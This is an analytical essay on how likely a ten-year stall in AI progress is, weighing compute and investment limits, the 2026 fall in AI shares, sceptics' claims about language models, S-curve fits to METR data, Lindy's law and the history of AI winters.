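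If Ord is right, most further gains from reasoning will have to come from models that think for longer, and users will pay for the extra thinking each time they use one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. An answer that is too expensive for most people today may be cheap in two years, so high prices delay the use of a new ability more than they prevent it. Epoch AI also thinks there is too little data on scaling reinforcement learning. This is a strong objection, because the training curves cover only one competition and two models, and OpenAI has published few others.

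Another reply is that a developer can let a model think for a long time, keep its best answers, and train the next model to produce them almost immediately. DeepMind used a process like this to make AlphaZero superhuman at Go. One critic proposed testing Ord's ratio by taking a model from before its 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning and letting it think 100 times longer. He doubted that it would match the finished model, and he is probably right, because reinforcement learning also teaches a model how to use a long chain of reasoning.

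Ord's calculation is a good reason not to expect more gains as cheap as those of 2024 and 2025. It doesn't show that overall progress must slow, because companies can also return to larger training runs on text and other data. 80,000 Hours says Anthropic probably did this with Mythos.

### How much slower progress would be

Effective compute, which combines computation and algorithms, gives a rough estimate of how much these limits would slow progress. Suppose computation has been growing fivefold a year (the top of Todd's range for recent growth) and better algorithms make it go three times as far each year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If growth in computation slows to 1.5-fold a year and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows 4.5-fold. Ability has risen steadily with each multiplication of computation, so growth rates should be compared by their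 logarithms. Log 4.5 / log 15 is about 0.56, so progress would continue at about 56% of its old pace.

| | Yearly growth in computation | Yearly growth from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share of the old pace | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth | 5× | 3× | 15× | 100% | 10 months |
| Computation slows | 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 56% | 18 months |
| Both slow | 1.5× | 1.5× | 2.25× | 30% | 34 months |

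The last row is more realistic than the middle one because better algorithms also depend on computation. At that pace, two years' worth of progress would take almost seven years, which fits Todd's estimate of five to seven.

Even so, effective compute would increase about 3,300-fold over ten years. It increased about 300,000-fold between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, the increase over the slow decade would be nearly two-thirds as large. People used to the pace of 2026 would find this slow, but the difference between the systems of 2027 and 2037 would still be obvious.

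The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a way to estimate how much further growth in effective compute would have to fall for progress to stall. If the index's recent rise of 14 points a year corresponds to 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, and a rise of less than 5 points is too small to be clear, then a ten-year stall would require the index to rise by less than half a point a year. That corresponds to effective compute growing by only about 10% a year. Companies would exceed that just by replacing their old chips with more efficient ones. If chips improved by 30% a year, keeping growth to 10% would require spending to fall by about 15% a year, ending the decade about 80% lower, and algorithms to stop improving altogether.

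A two-year stall could happen much more easily. Effective compute could grow by up to about 60% a year without a clear rise in the index, so progress would stall if computation stopped growing while algorithms improved by 50% a year. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could stop that growth in computation by destroying TSMC's factories, and in February 2025 forecasters on Metaculus gave an invasion before 2030 a 25% chance. Todd expects that AI would still improve for a while on the chips already installed, and that new factories elsewhere could restore supply within a couple of years.

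These figures are all based on the assumption that increases in effective compute will keep improving AI as they have until now. If they stopped doing so, progress could stall because the methods had failed, even if chips and money remained plentiful.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Recent market falls have raised doubts about whether the money will last. US technology shares peaked on 6 October 2026 and fell sharply in November, when investors worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would delay data centres. By 25 November, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*, an index of chip companies had fallen more than 43% from its June record. Anthropic's shares, sold to the public the week before, were trading 11% below the offering price. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, yielded almost 18%, a sign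 that lenders saw a real danger of default.

Falling share prices slow AI only if they make it too expensive for companies to raise money and those companies then build less. The most basic worry is that AI won't earn enough to justify the investment. Bloomberg Opinion reported that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter, after growing by 140% in a quarter earlier in the year. This is a big slowdown, but no company could have kept up the earlier rate, which would multiply revenue 33-fold in a year. Growth of 50% a quarter still multiplies revenue fivefold in a year, about as fast as revenue across the leading developers has been growing.

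The level of revenue is more troubling. The Business Times puts Microsoft's and Amazon's combined AI revenue at $60–70 billion a year, against about $400 billion of capital spending in 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a data centre earns money for more than one year, but to pay for itself in four years the investment would need to bring in $100 billion a year on top of running costs. Cheaper competitors are also taking business from the leading developers. Bloomberg Opinion cites a September survey of 200 companies in which models that anyone can download and run accounted for more than a third of AI use, up from 23% a year earlier.

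Companies increasingly borrow to cover the gap. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could invest $1,163 billion in 2027 and be left about $163 billion short of cash. But this implies that their businesses would generate about $1 trillion, so even without borrowing they could in principle invest more than the roughly $800 billion that analysts expected from the five largest in 2026, though shareholders might object. Weaker companies can't fund their spending this way. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* notes that one ratings agency had cut Oracle, a major supplier of computing power to OpenAI, to one notch above junk.

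OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed to a crash than the cloud giants. Bloomberg Opinion puts their expected spending on computing at $1.3 trillion through 2030, far more than they earn. A crash could hurt these two frontier developers even if total spending held up. Google can pay for its own research, and the cloud companies own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and might support them. Even so, competition at the frontier would probably weaken.

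Spending plans had barely changed by the end of October. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its plan for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. In November, Nvidia raised its forecast for the next fiscal year. These figures are only partly reassuring, because companies placed many of the orders before share prices fell.

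Teleborsa's *BofA, gestori hanno ridotto l'esposizione al settore tech nella misura più ampia* (2026) reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's monthly survey expected one of the large AI cloud companies to announce a cut in investment within six months, up from 30% in October. Like the LEAP panel's 28%, this is a share of respondents, not a probability. One company could also cut its investment while the others expanded enough for total spending to rise. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports a more optimistic view from strategists at Morgan Stanley, who thought the spending boom could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk". So far, the crash has affected investors' confidence much more than the supply of computation.

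### What the railway and fibre-optic busts suggest

Earlier investment busts ruined investors but did not end the technologies they had funded. Britain's railway mania collapsed in 1847, and thousands of people lost their money. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies invested roughly $500 billion in their networks, and by 2001 less than a tenth of the optical fibre laid in America was in use. WorldCom and dozens of other companies collapsed. But the railways kept running, and the fibre eventually filled with internet traffic. The historian John Turner, whom Mint cites, calls such episodes "useful bubbles" because society keeps the infrastructure even when its funders lose money.

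AI investment would leave less behind after a crash than earlier booms did. The Business Times notes that railway track and fibre stayed productive for decades, whereas an AI chip may do so for only two to five years. This overstates the problem somewhat, because chips lose value mainly when better ones replace them. If a crash kept companies from buying new chips, the old ones would be worth running for longer. Buildings, power connections, trained models and what researchers had learned would also survive.

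A more important difference is that AI progress has depended on continuous building. After a crash, people could go on using existing AI models, just as they could travel on existing railways without anyone laying more track. But a better model has usually needed more computation than the last one, so a crash would harm the growth of AI's abilities much more than its use. The later success of railways and the internet is therefore only partly reassuring.

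A crash would still have to be extraordinarily deep to stop computation from growing for long. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest investors spent about $250 billion in 2024. If they halved their 2026 spending, they would still invest nearly 50% more than in 2024, and most of the chips they bought in the last few years would keep running. Total computation would keep growing until purchases fell below the number needed to replace old chips. Even then, developers could protect their largest training runs for a while by taking chips from other uses.

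A severe crash could plausibly stall progress for a year or two, especially if OpenAI or Anthropic failed and nobody quickly took over their research. A ten-year stall would require investors to stay away for most of a decade from a technology that already earns about $100 billion a year, even as chips got cheaper and better algorithms made each new training run better value for money.

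## The argument that present methods lack something essential

The estimates of a slowdown so far assume that more effective compute will keep making AI more capable. Some sceptics reject that assumption because they think large language models (LLMs), which first learn to predict text, lack an ability that general intelligence requires, and that larger models or longer training can't provide it. Most of them still expect LLMs to get better at some things but level off short of AGI, which isn't the same as predicting a stall.

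### Learning from few examples

People learn new skills from much less experience than AI does. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar imitated recorded human games and then played against itself for 60,000 years of game time. That is more than 2,500 times as much practice as even a professional would have had by playing 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, which comes to about 23 years.

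Released AI models also mostly stop learning, because developers fix their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Some top StarCraft players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because they had played it often enough to learn how to beat it. The post's author thinks AI has the advantage in a best-of-five match played in one sitting, but a person would have the advantage in a best-of-100 match spread over a month. Most jobs are more like the longer match, since circumstances keep changing. AI also has hardly any recordings to learn from for some skills, such as psychotherapy or closed-door negotiation.

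This is the main reason for the author's forecast of well under a 1 in 1,000 chance of AGI by the end of 2032. A later footnote gives a chance of under 1 in 5,000 by the end of 2034.

The factor of 2,500 probably overstates the handicap. AlphaStar had learned only StarCraft, whereas a language model starts a new task already trained on much of what people have written, and it can often learn a pattern from a few examples in its instructions. The slow learning also has to happen only once, because developers can copy a trained model millions of times. But these advantages help less with a job that keeps changing. An assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 demonstrations of a task that a new colleague learned from five.

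The post also claims that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubts that a million times more scale would change this. Mathematical results from 2026 are strong evidence against that claim. One AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, and OpenAI reported a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) says AI is having a big impact on physics too. The post's point about learning from experience has held up better, since models still struggled in July on EBR-bench, the board-game test of whether AI improves with repeated attempts.

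Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have read. He wants AI to learn how the world changes by watching video, and has left Meta to build systems that do this.

LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes. Suppose each word has a probability e of introducing an error that later words can't correct. An answer of n words then has a (1 − e)^n chance of being correct. If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-word answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-word answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

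The argument's weak point is its assumption that e stays roughly the same. Reasoning models often notice their mistakes and go back, so most mistakes are recoverable. If a model writes 100,000 words on a long task and succeeds half the time, its rate of fatal errors can't be more than about 1 in 144,000 words. METR's 50% horizon of more than 16 hours is therefore hard to reconcile with the pessimistic version of LeCun's formula. In January 2025, LeCun gave the present kind of language model a shelf life of three to five years, which would end between 2028 and 2030. So far, companies have kept language models at the centre of their systems.

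Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. In a 2025 interview, he said that they have no real goal, so they have no way to judge whether an action turned out well, and therefore can't learn on the job. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models. Training on problems with checkable answers partly meets his objection, because the model gets feedback on whether it succeeded. But that feedback usually ends when the developer releases the model, so this training doesn't address his point about learning on the job.

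### Work that is hard to check

*A Bear Case*, an online essay from March 2025, predicts that reinforcement learning will keep working where answers are easy to check but won't spread far beyond that. It describes a model's abilities as covering scattered problems whose solutions were in the training data, along with problems very similar to them. A model may therefore do one task very well and fail at another that anyone who could do the first would find just as easy. Long projects expose this weakness because they move steadily further from the patterns the model has memorised.

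The author thinks people overlook this gap because they do the hardest part themselves. A scientist might choose a problem where a discovery is easy to make, ask AI for ten hypotheses and pick the right one. That choice involves very little information, but if the model had to make it alone, it would pick the good idea no more often than chance.

The author expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and he expected this pattern to continue through GPT-6. His prediction is hard to score because he was thinking of ever larger training runs on text, whereas much of the progress came from reasoning training. Epoch AI's figure of only 6 points a year for models without reasoning training gives his prediction some support.

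He mostly expected AI to succeed on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, but allowed that it might take years. Epoch AI declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026. He did not expect longer reasoning to solve mathematics as a whole, and wrote that if it did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. Mathematics isn't solved, but AI has progressed far enough that a reader should take this caveat seriously.

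These successes don't refute his main claim, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. For instance, anyone can test a proposed counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with routine algebra. He also argued that judging which ideas are worth pursuing is hard to check even in mathematics. Solving famous problems is weak evidence that models can make this judgement, since people had already decided that those problems mattered. METR's finding that models do worse where work calls for judgement also fits his view.

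He expects language models to be very useful tools by the 2030s but not to become AGI. He thinks few major insights are missing, and guesses that a different approach will produce AGI in 5 to 15 years, between 2030 and 2040. So even this bear case isn't a forecast that AI as a whole will stall for a decade. He had expected the evidence to rule out rival views by the end of 2025, and it clearly hasn't.

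### Shallow and deep thinking

Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, attributes the plateau he expects to the design of the models. He uses "shallow thinking" for recall and step-by-step reasoning, including arithmetic of any complexity. He uses "deep thinking" for what happens when the unconscious mind makes a useful new connection, as when someone thinks of a good joke or a scientific idea. In his view, language models have improved greatly at shallow thinking but hardly at all at deep thinking. He admits he bases this on intuition from using them as a programmer.

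Lunt's explanation starts with the structure of the network. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and information passes through them in order for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. The model therefore can't solve a problem that needs more than 96 sequential steps within one token unless it has memorised the answer. Lunt's example is the Collatz sequence for 27. The rule is to halve an even number, or triple an odd one and add 1, until reaching 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps.

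Each layer is also very wide, up to 49,152 units in GPT-3. Lunt thinks this gives the model room to memorise facts separately. It might learn that correlation isn't causation once for psychology and again for software testing, without forming the general idea that would connect them.

A model can get around the depth limit by writing down intermediate steps, because each new token gives it another pass through the layers. While writing a token, it can look up the internal results it computed for earlier ones, so Lunt is too harsh in comparing the process to thinking for ten seconds, writing one word, and then losing all memory except the words on the page. But a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the chosen token, which is a real bottleneck. Results in mathematics suggest that this bottleneck often only increases the computation needed for a discovery, rather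 than preventing it.

Lunt's predictions are for the end of 2027, so they have 13 months left to run.

| Prediction | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| People broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing | Unlikely on present trends, since Epoch AI finds no slowdown |
| AI isn't meaningfully improving itself | Probably wrong if speeding up AI research counts |
| AI makes no important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Looks wrong for mathematics |
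| AI doesn't outperform most programmers or AI researchers | Disputed, with much better results on checkable projects than on real research |
| AI can beat a wide variety of unfamiliar video games | Open |

The third row is the most damaging to Lunt's theory. He explained success in mathematics olympiads as recall plus shallow thinking, because models had seen millions of similar problems. That explanation doesn't work well for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. He could call such problems shallow too, but then the category would cover much of what people mean by scientific discovery.

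### A plateau for language models only

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued since 2023 that language models will probably level off before they can transform the world. In June 2026, he kept the argument but said he regretted the word "plateau", because language models may keep improving at many things while always being bad at others that matter. Similarly, each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the last, but no version would ever score more than 50% on a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

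Byrnes thinks powerful AI needs reinforcement learning to play the central role it plays in the human brain. In 2023, language models used it only in a finishing stage, which he took as evidence that researchers didn't know how to make it work well. Leading companies now use most of their training computation for reinforcement learning, which weakens that evidence. Byrnes still doubts that further training can turn a model built by imitation into one that truly learns all the time. He keeps some of his reasons private because he fears they could help people build dangerous AI, so outsiders can't fully assess his case.

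He is sceptical about language models but doesn't expect a long wait for AGI. He considers 10 or 20 years from 2023 more than enough time for researchers to invent a method, refine it and scale it up, though he doesn't claim that they will. He predicted more firmly that transformative AI wouldn't arrive in 2023 and probably wouldn't arrive in 2024. Both predictions were correct, but they were too easy to earn him much credit.

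Byrnes also thinks the new method might need no more computation than GPT-4 did. He estimates that the brain performs fewer operations per second than one good AI chip, which performs about 10^15. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's rate at least 100,000 times higher. If Byrnes is right, the main thing missing is an idea, and once someone had it, a shortage of chips would hardly delay AGI.

### The AAAI survey and the AI100 report

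In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. This result doesn't measure how fast respondents expected AI to progress, though people often quote it as evidence that progress will stall. Someone who gave either answer could still expect scaled-up models to improve for decades without becoming AGI, or expect a new approach within five years.

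The 76% is also a share of respondents, not a probability. Suppose one respondent gives scaling alone a 30% chance of producing AGI by 2045 and, if it fails, gives other methods a 60% chance of producing it by then. She would answer "unlikely", yet her overall probability of AGI by 2045 would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. The survey shows that most respondents thought something was missing, but not how long they expected it would take to find or whether they would count a later training method as a "current approach".

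A more recent expert report, Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), is the third from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which is hosted by Stanford University and reports every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the panel. According to the takeaways reproduced in Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (2026), scaling drove the main advances of the last five years but "is running into data and compute constraints". The panel thinks these constraints are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and towards using more computation to answer each question.

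Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel expects the next phase to also rely on smarter algorithms and smaller models. Her headline is stronger than the panel's takeaway. The panel describes a change in where progress comes from, and concludes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. It doesn't forecast whether the pace will continue. The report is good evidence that informed researchers see limits to building ever larger models, but weak evidence that progress will stall.

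### How long a new method would take

AI developers have overcome supposed limits before, as they did in 2024 by training models to reason. Scott Alexander argued in 2026 that even if progress required a new paradigm, we shouldn't necessarily expect a long delay. Companies have limited reason to look for a replacement while scaling still works. If it stopped working, they could all redirect their researchers and computers to finding one at once.

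A successor would also start with more computing power than today's models did. Researchers published the transformer, the network design behind language models, in 2017, but it didn't reach the general public as ChatGPT until 2022, partly because building and paying for large enough computers took time. A method discovered in 2028 could run in data centres that already exist.

Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that more effort will reliably find what present methods lack. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for reasoning with uncertain evidence, in 1982. Byrnes asks why nobody had published it 20 years earlier, when mainframe computers could already have run it. Researchers have also known for decades that people plan in layers, deciding to visit Paris before working out how to get to the airport. They have tried hard to give AI the same skill through reinforcement learning,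 with disappointing results for most of that time.

Alexander's argument is stronger if investment continues, because the researchers who would look for a new method depend on the investors who paid for the old one. If progress stopped and AI shares collapsed, companies might dismiss researchers when they needed them most. A gradual decline would be better for the search than a sudden one, because companies could redirect their efforts while their existing products still earned money.

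AI's record of overcoming apparent limits is also less reassuring than it looks. Reasoning training was added to existing language models, so developers could keep almost everything they had built, but a method that learned continually from experience might require them to start again. However, *A Bear Case* says the different approach needed could be only a slight change to the design of language models. If so, the claim that LLMs will level off could be true but make little practical difference.

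### Whether tests show general ability

Sceptics reply that this progress may be less general than it seems. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that AI reached gold-medal standard at a mathematics olympiad, while the best model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. In a person, the first ability would be good evidence of the second. Developers could probably improve clock reading by training models on more examples. But if they had to fix every such gap separately, rising test scores would be a poor guide to how well AI would do a job it hadn't been trained for.

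The sceptics also explain why tests mislead. *A Bear Case* reports that its author expected METR's tasks to contain some hidden simplification before looking at them, and then found that they were cleaner than real work. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that benchmarks stay fixed while real tasks change. It suggests that a crash in AI company valuations would be better evidence, because businesses care about results rather than scores. This autumn's fall in AI shares is a poor test of that, because investors weren't reacting to a halt in AI's abilities.

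The rejoinder weakens the evidence from particular scores, but it doesn't apply to the open problems that language models have solved, because the answers weren't in the training data and nobody designed the problems to be easy for AI. The sceptical case has therefore narrowed. In late 2026, it is much harder to argue that language models can't discover anything than that they can't learn a changing job as people do.

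Sceptics also need to say what would change their minds before AGI arrives. When a reader asked this about *A Bear Case*, another complained that the answers, which included beating Pokémon without practice, amounted to waiting for AGI. A third replied that people had once thought chess required general intelligence too, so a machine might pass any of these tests without having it. That defence is fair, but a theory that fits every result short of AGI does little to predict when AGI will come. A better test would be to give one AI system an unfamiliar job whose demands change every week, let it keep whatever it learns, and see whether after three months it needs as little correction as a person hired at the same time.

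## How likely a stall is to begin and to last ten years

Shortages of inputs and gaps in present methods are reasons to think AI progress could halt, but neither establishes how likely a halt is. One way to try to estimate that likelihood is to examine what kind of curve measurements of AI progress follow.

### The S-curve in METR's data

Exponential growth means doubling at regular intervals. An S-curve, or sigmoid, begins in almost the same way, reaches a turning point at half its final height, and then flattens towards a ceiling. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's time horizons fit an S-curve whose turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

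They used the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). They fitted an S-curve to the models' 50% time horizons by adjusting its height, steepness and date. The average squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

The comparison favours the S-curve for two reasons. An S-curve has three adjustable numbers and an exponential only two, so it can fit any set of points more closely. Ge and colleagues also measured errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to logarithms. With errors measured in minutes, missing a two-hour horizon by 30 minutes adds 900 to the squared error, while putting GPT-4 at eight minutes instead of four adds only 16. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error would be the larger one. The result of Ge and colleagues' comparison therefore depends almost entirely on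 the last few models.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that the comparison isn't fair and that they judged each curve on the data used to fit it. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they still consider continued exponential growth plausible.

Their simple S-curve failed almost immediately. It put the turning point in June 2025. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling could not be much above four and a half hours. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that by mid-January, before the paper appeared, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and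 on the new ones the ceiling would be about six hours. The bottom of the interval is just compatible with that ceiling, but a later model's horizon of more than 16 hours exceeds it.

### A product of S-curves

The paper's second model treats ability as the product of two parts, the base model and its training in reasoning, and gives each part its own S-curve. On this fit, base models passed their turning point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

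Ge and colleagues also prove that if several S-curves have evenly spaced turning points, their product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly each time another curve levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. So a trend can look exponential for years because new methods keep arriving, and it ends when they stop. They leave open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

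Broad measures haven't shown the flattening that this model projected for the second half of 2026. In November, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was above its trend. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found quick gains on work relevant to AI research, though the gains were becoming harder to measure.

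Results on messier work support the S-curve more strongly. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Those results come from a single point in time, so they don't show whether the weakness is shrinking. Naam has data from June to October, when the length of real research task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is evidence of slow growth on messy work, but not of a halt.

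OpenAI has since released figures that bear on the base-model half of the theory. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's scores for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years. So base models at OpenAI did level off, much as the theory assumed, while overall progress came from reasoning training.

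But the scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises a footnote that describes a steep acceleration in 2026. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computation. A single S-curve can't flatten for three years and then rise steeply. Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text. If the pattern is real, though, it is a good example of a plateau in one part of AI that ended because researchers kept working on it.

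### Why early data can't identify the ceiling

An S-curve with ceiling K has the formula h = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where m is the date of the turning point and r is the early growth rate. Long before m, the curve is almost exactly the exponential E = K·e^(r(t − m)). Because h = E × (1 − h/K), an S-curve at 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential.

| Doubling times left before the turning point | How far the S-curve is below the exponential |
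|---|---|
| 4 | 6% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |

Changing METR's tasks can move a model's time horizon by about a third. A shortfall from exponential growth smaller than that is easy to miss, so a slowdown would become visible only about one doubling time before the turning point, or roughly four months at the recent pace. Until then, a ceiling of 100 hours and a ceiling of 10,000 hours would fit the data about equally well.

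Conversely, an exponential looks like an S-curve if two or three models in a row score slightly below the trend, and the fitted ceiling will then sit just above the latest result. Better statistics can't do much about this. Choosing between ceilings requires some knowledge of what produces the growth, such as how many more chips companies can buy.

### Lindy's law

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander challenges the S-curve argument. He agrees that every exponential must flatten eventually, but thinks this is very little help in predicting when. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters predicted the same for the growth of solar power. Both trends continued for years. He picked these cases because the forecasts were embarrassing, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

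Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for a trend that nobody understands, which means expecting it to last about as long again as it already has. This assumes that today is a random moment in the trend's life, so the share of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A trend that has lasted T years ends within t more years only if that share is above T/(T + t), which has probability 1 − T/(T + t), or t/(T + t).

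Alexander dates the present era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22%. Other starting dates give quite different answers.

| Start of the trend | Age | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 years | 12.5% | 42% |
| 2019, when companies began scaling up language models | 7 years | 22% | 59% |
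| Spring 2024, when the Epoch index sped up | 2.5 years | 44% | 80% |

These are the chances that the trend ends, which could happen without a stall. Progress could accelerate, as it did in 2024 and, METR's findings suggest, again at Anthropic after October 2025. It could also slow down without stalling. Under the rule's assumptions, the figures are therefore upper limits on the chance of a stall, and the true numbers should be well below them.

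The rule has serious problems, the first being that its result depends on when we say the trend began. If the faster pace at Anthropic counts as a new trend, that trend is about a year old, and the rule gives it a two-thirds chance of ending within two years. It would be strange to conclude from a burst of progress that progress is about to stop.

The assumption about a random moment is also doubtful, because people ask this question when a trend has become famous or seems to be faltering.

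The formula also fits only some kinds of process. A person who has reached 90 doesn't have an even chance of reaching 180, because people wear out. For a process with a constant risk of ending each year, age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. AI progress resembles the ageing person in that spending on training has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the longer this continues, the closer spending gets to the size of the economy. Lindy's law could therefore overestimate how long the trend will last. Alexander doesn't know what the distribution behind his 22% would mean for AI.

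He offers the rule only to people who choose not to model the causes, and it works best as a check on their estimates. Someone who gives a break in the next two years a 90% chance, or a 1% chance, needs a reason beyond the shape of a graph.

### The three conditions

A ten-year stall requires that clear gains stop altogether, nothing restores them soon, and the halt then persists. The table gives invented but defensible probabilities for a stall that begins by the end of 2028, assuming nobody stops AI on purpose. Each probability assumes that the conditions in the rows above it have been met.

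| Condition | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gains stop by the end of 2028 | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| Nothing restores them within two years | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| The halt lasts another eight years | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Ten-year stall | 0.03% | 0.6% | 6% |

The middle values have some basis. For the first condition, Lindy's law gives a 22% chance of any break in the next two years, and accelerations and slowdowns should account for at least half of that. For the second, 80,000 Hours counts a new driver of AI progress every year or two. If new drivers arrive at random, once every 18 months on average, the chance of none in two years is e^(−2/1.5), or 26%. For the third, Lindy's law gives a halt that has already lasted two years a 2/10 chance of reaching ten.

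The third condition matters most. With the other two at their middle values, moving it from low to high raises the answer from 0.15% to 1.5%, a factor of ten. Doing the same with the first condition raises it by a factor of five, and with the second by a factor of four. These differences partly reflect the ranges in the table, but the third range is wide because hardly anyone has evidence about that condition. If new drivers still arrived every 18 months on average, the chance of another eight years without one would be only 0.5%. But two years without any would suggest that they had become rarer. If the average wait had grown to ten years, the chance would be 45%.

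A forecaster who is unsure which column is right should average the three results rather than settle on 0.6%. The values for the three conditions are probably high together or low together, because a deep financial crash could make all three more likely. If each column has a one-third chance of being right, the average is 2.2%, nearly all of it from the high column.

Shorter stalls are much more likely. Based on the first two conditions alone, a two-year stall has a 3% chance in the middle column and 12% in the high one. The probability also depends on when the stall may start. If clear gains have a 10% chance of stopping in every two-year period, they have a 41% chance of stopping at some point in the next ten years. The middle estimate for a ten-year stall that begins by the end of 2036 is then about 2.5%. A forecast of "no clear rise between 2027 and 2037" requires the stall to begin at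 once, so its probability is less than 0.6% on the same assumptions.

### How long halts last

AI's own precedents for a stall are the two "AI winters", when funders lost faith in the field. Writers usually date the first to 1974–1980 and the second to 1987–1993, or about six years each. Some extend the second to 2000, which makes it 13 years long, and anyone who thinks AI was still stagnant in the early 2000s would extend it further.

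The AI winters are hard to date because funding and reputation rose and fell at different times in different countries. In Britain, funding fell after the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI research had not produced the results promised. The second winter followed the 1987 collapse of the market for Lisp machines, specialised computers for running AI programs. Companies also found that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, were expensive to maintain.

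Research continued through both winters and the best systems kept improving, so neither winter was a stall in ability. In 1979 a program beat the world backgammon champion in a short match, partly through lucky dice rolls. In 1988 the chess computer Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament. A year later, researchers at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, an early success for the methods behind today's AI. If the second winter lasted until 2000, it also includes Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997.

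AI has had no ten-year stall in the seven decades since the field began in 1956. This is weaker evidence against a future stall than it sounds, because even if the chance of one were 10% per decade, there would be a 48% chance of seven decades without one.

The AI winters are better evidence of how long investors stay away after a disappointment, which seems to be six years or more. An absence that long would do more damage now than it did then. In the 1980s, a few researchers could make progress on a university computer, and computers got faster every year regardless of AI budgets. Today's leading systems need training runs that cost billions of dollars. But AI earned very little in 1987, and today's revenue would give investors a reason to return sooner, unless it collapsed too.

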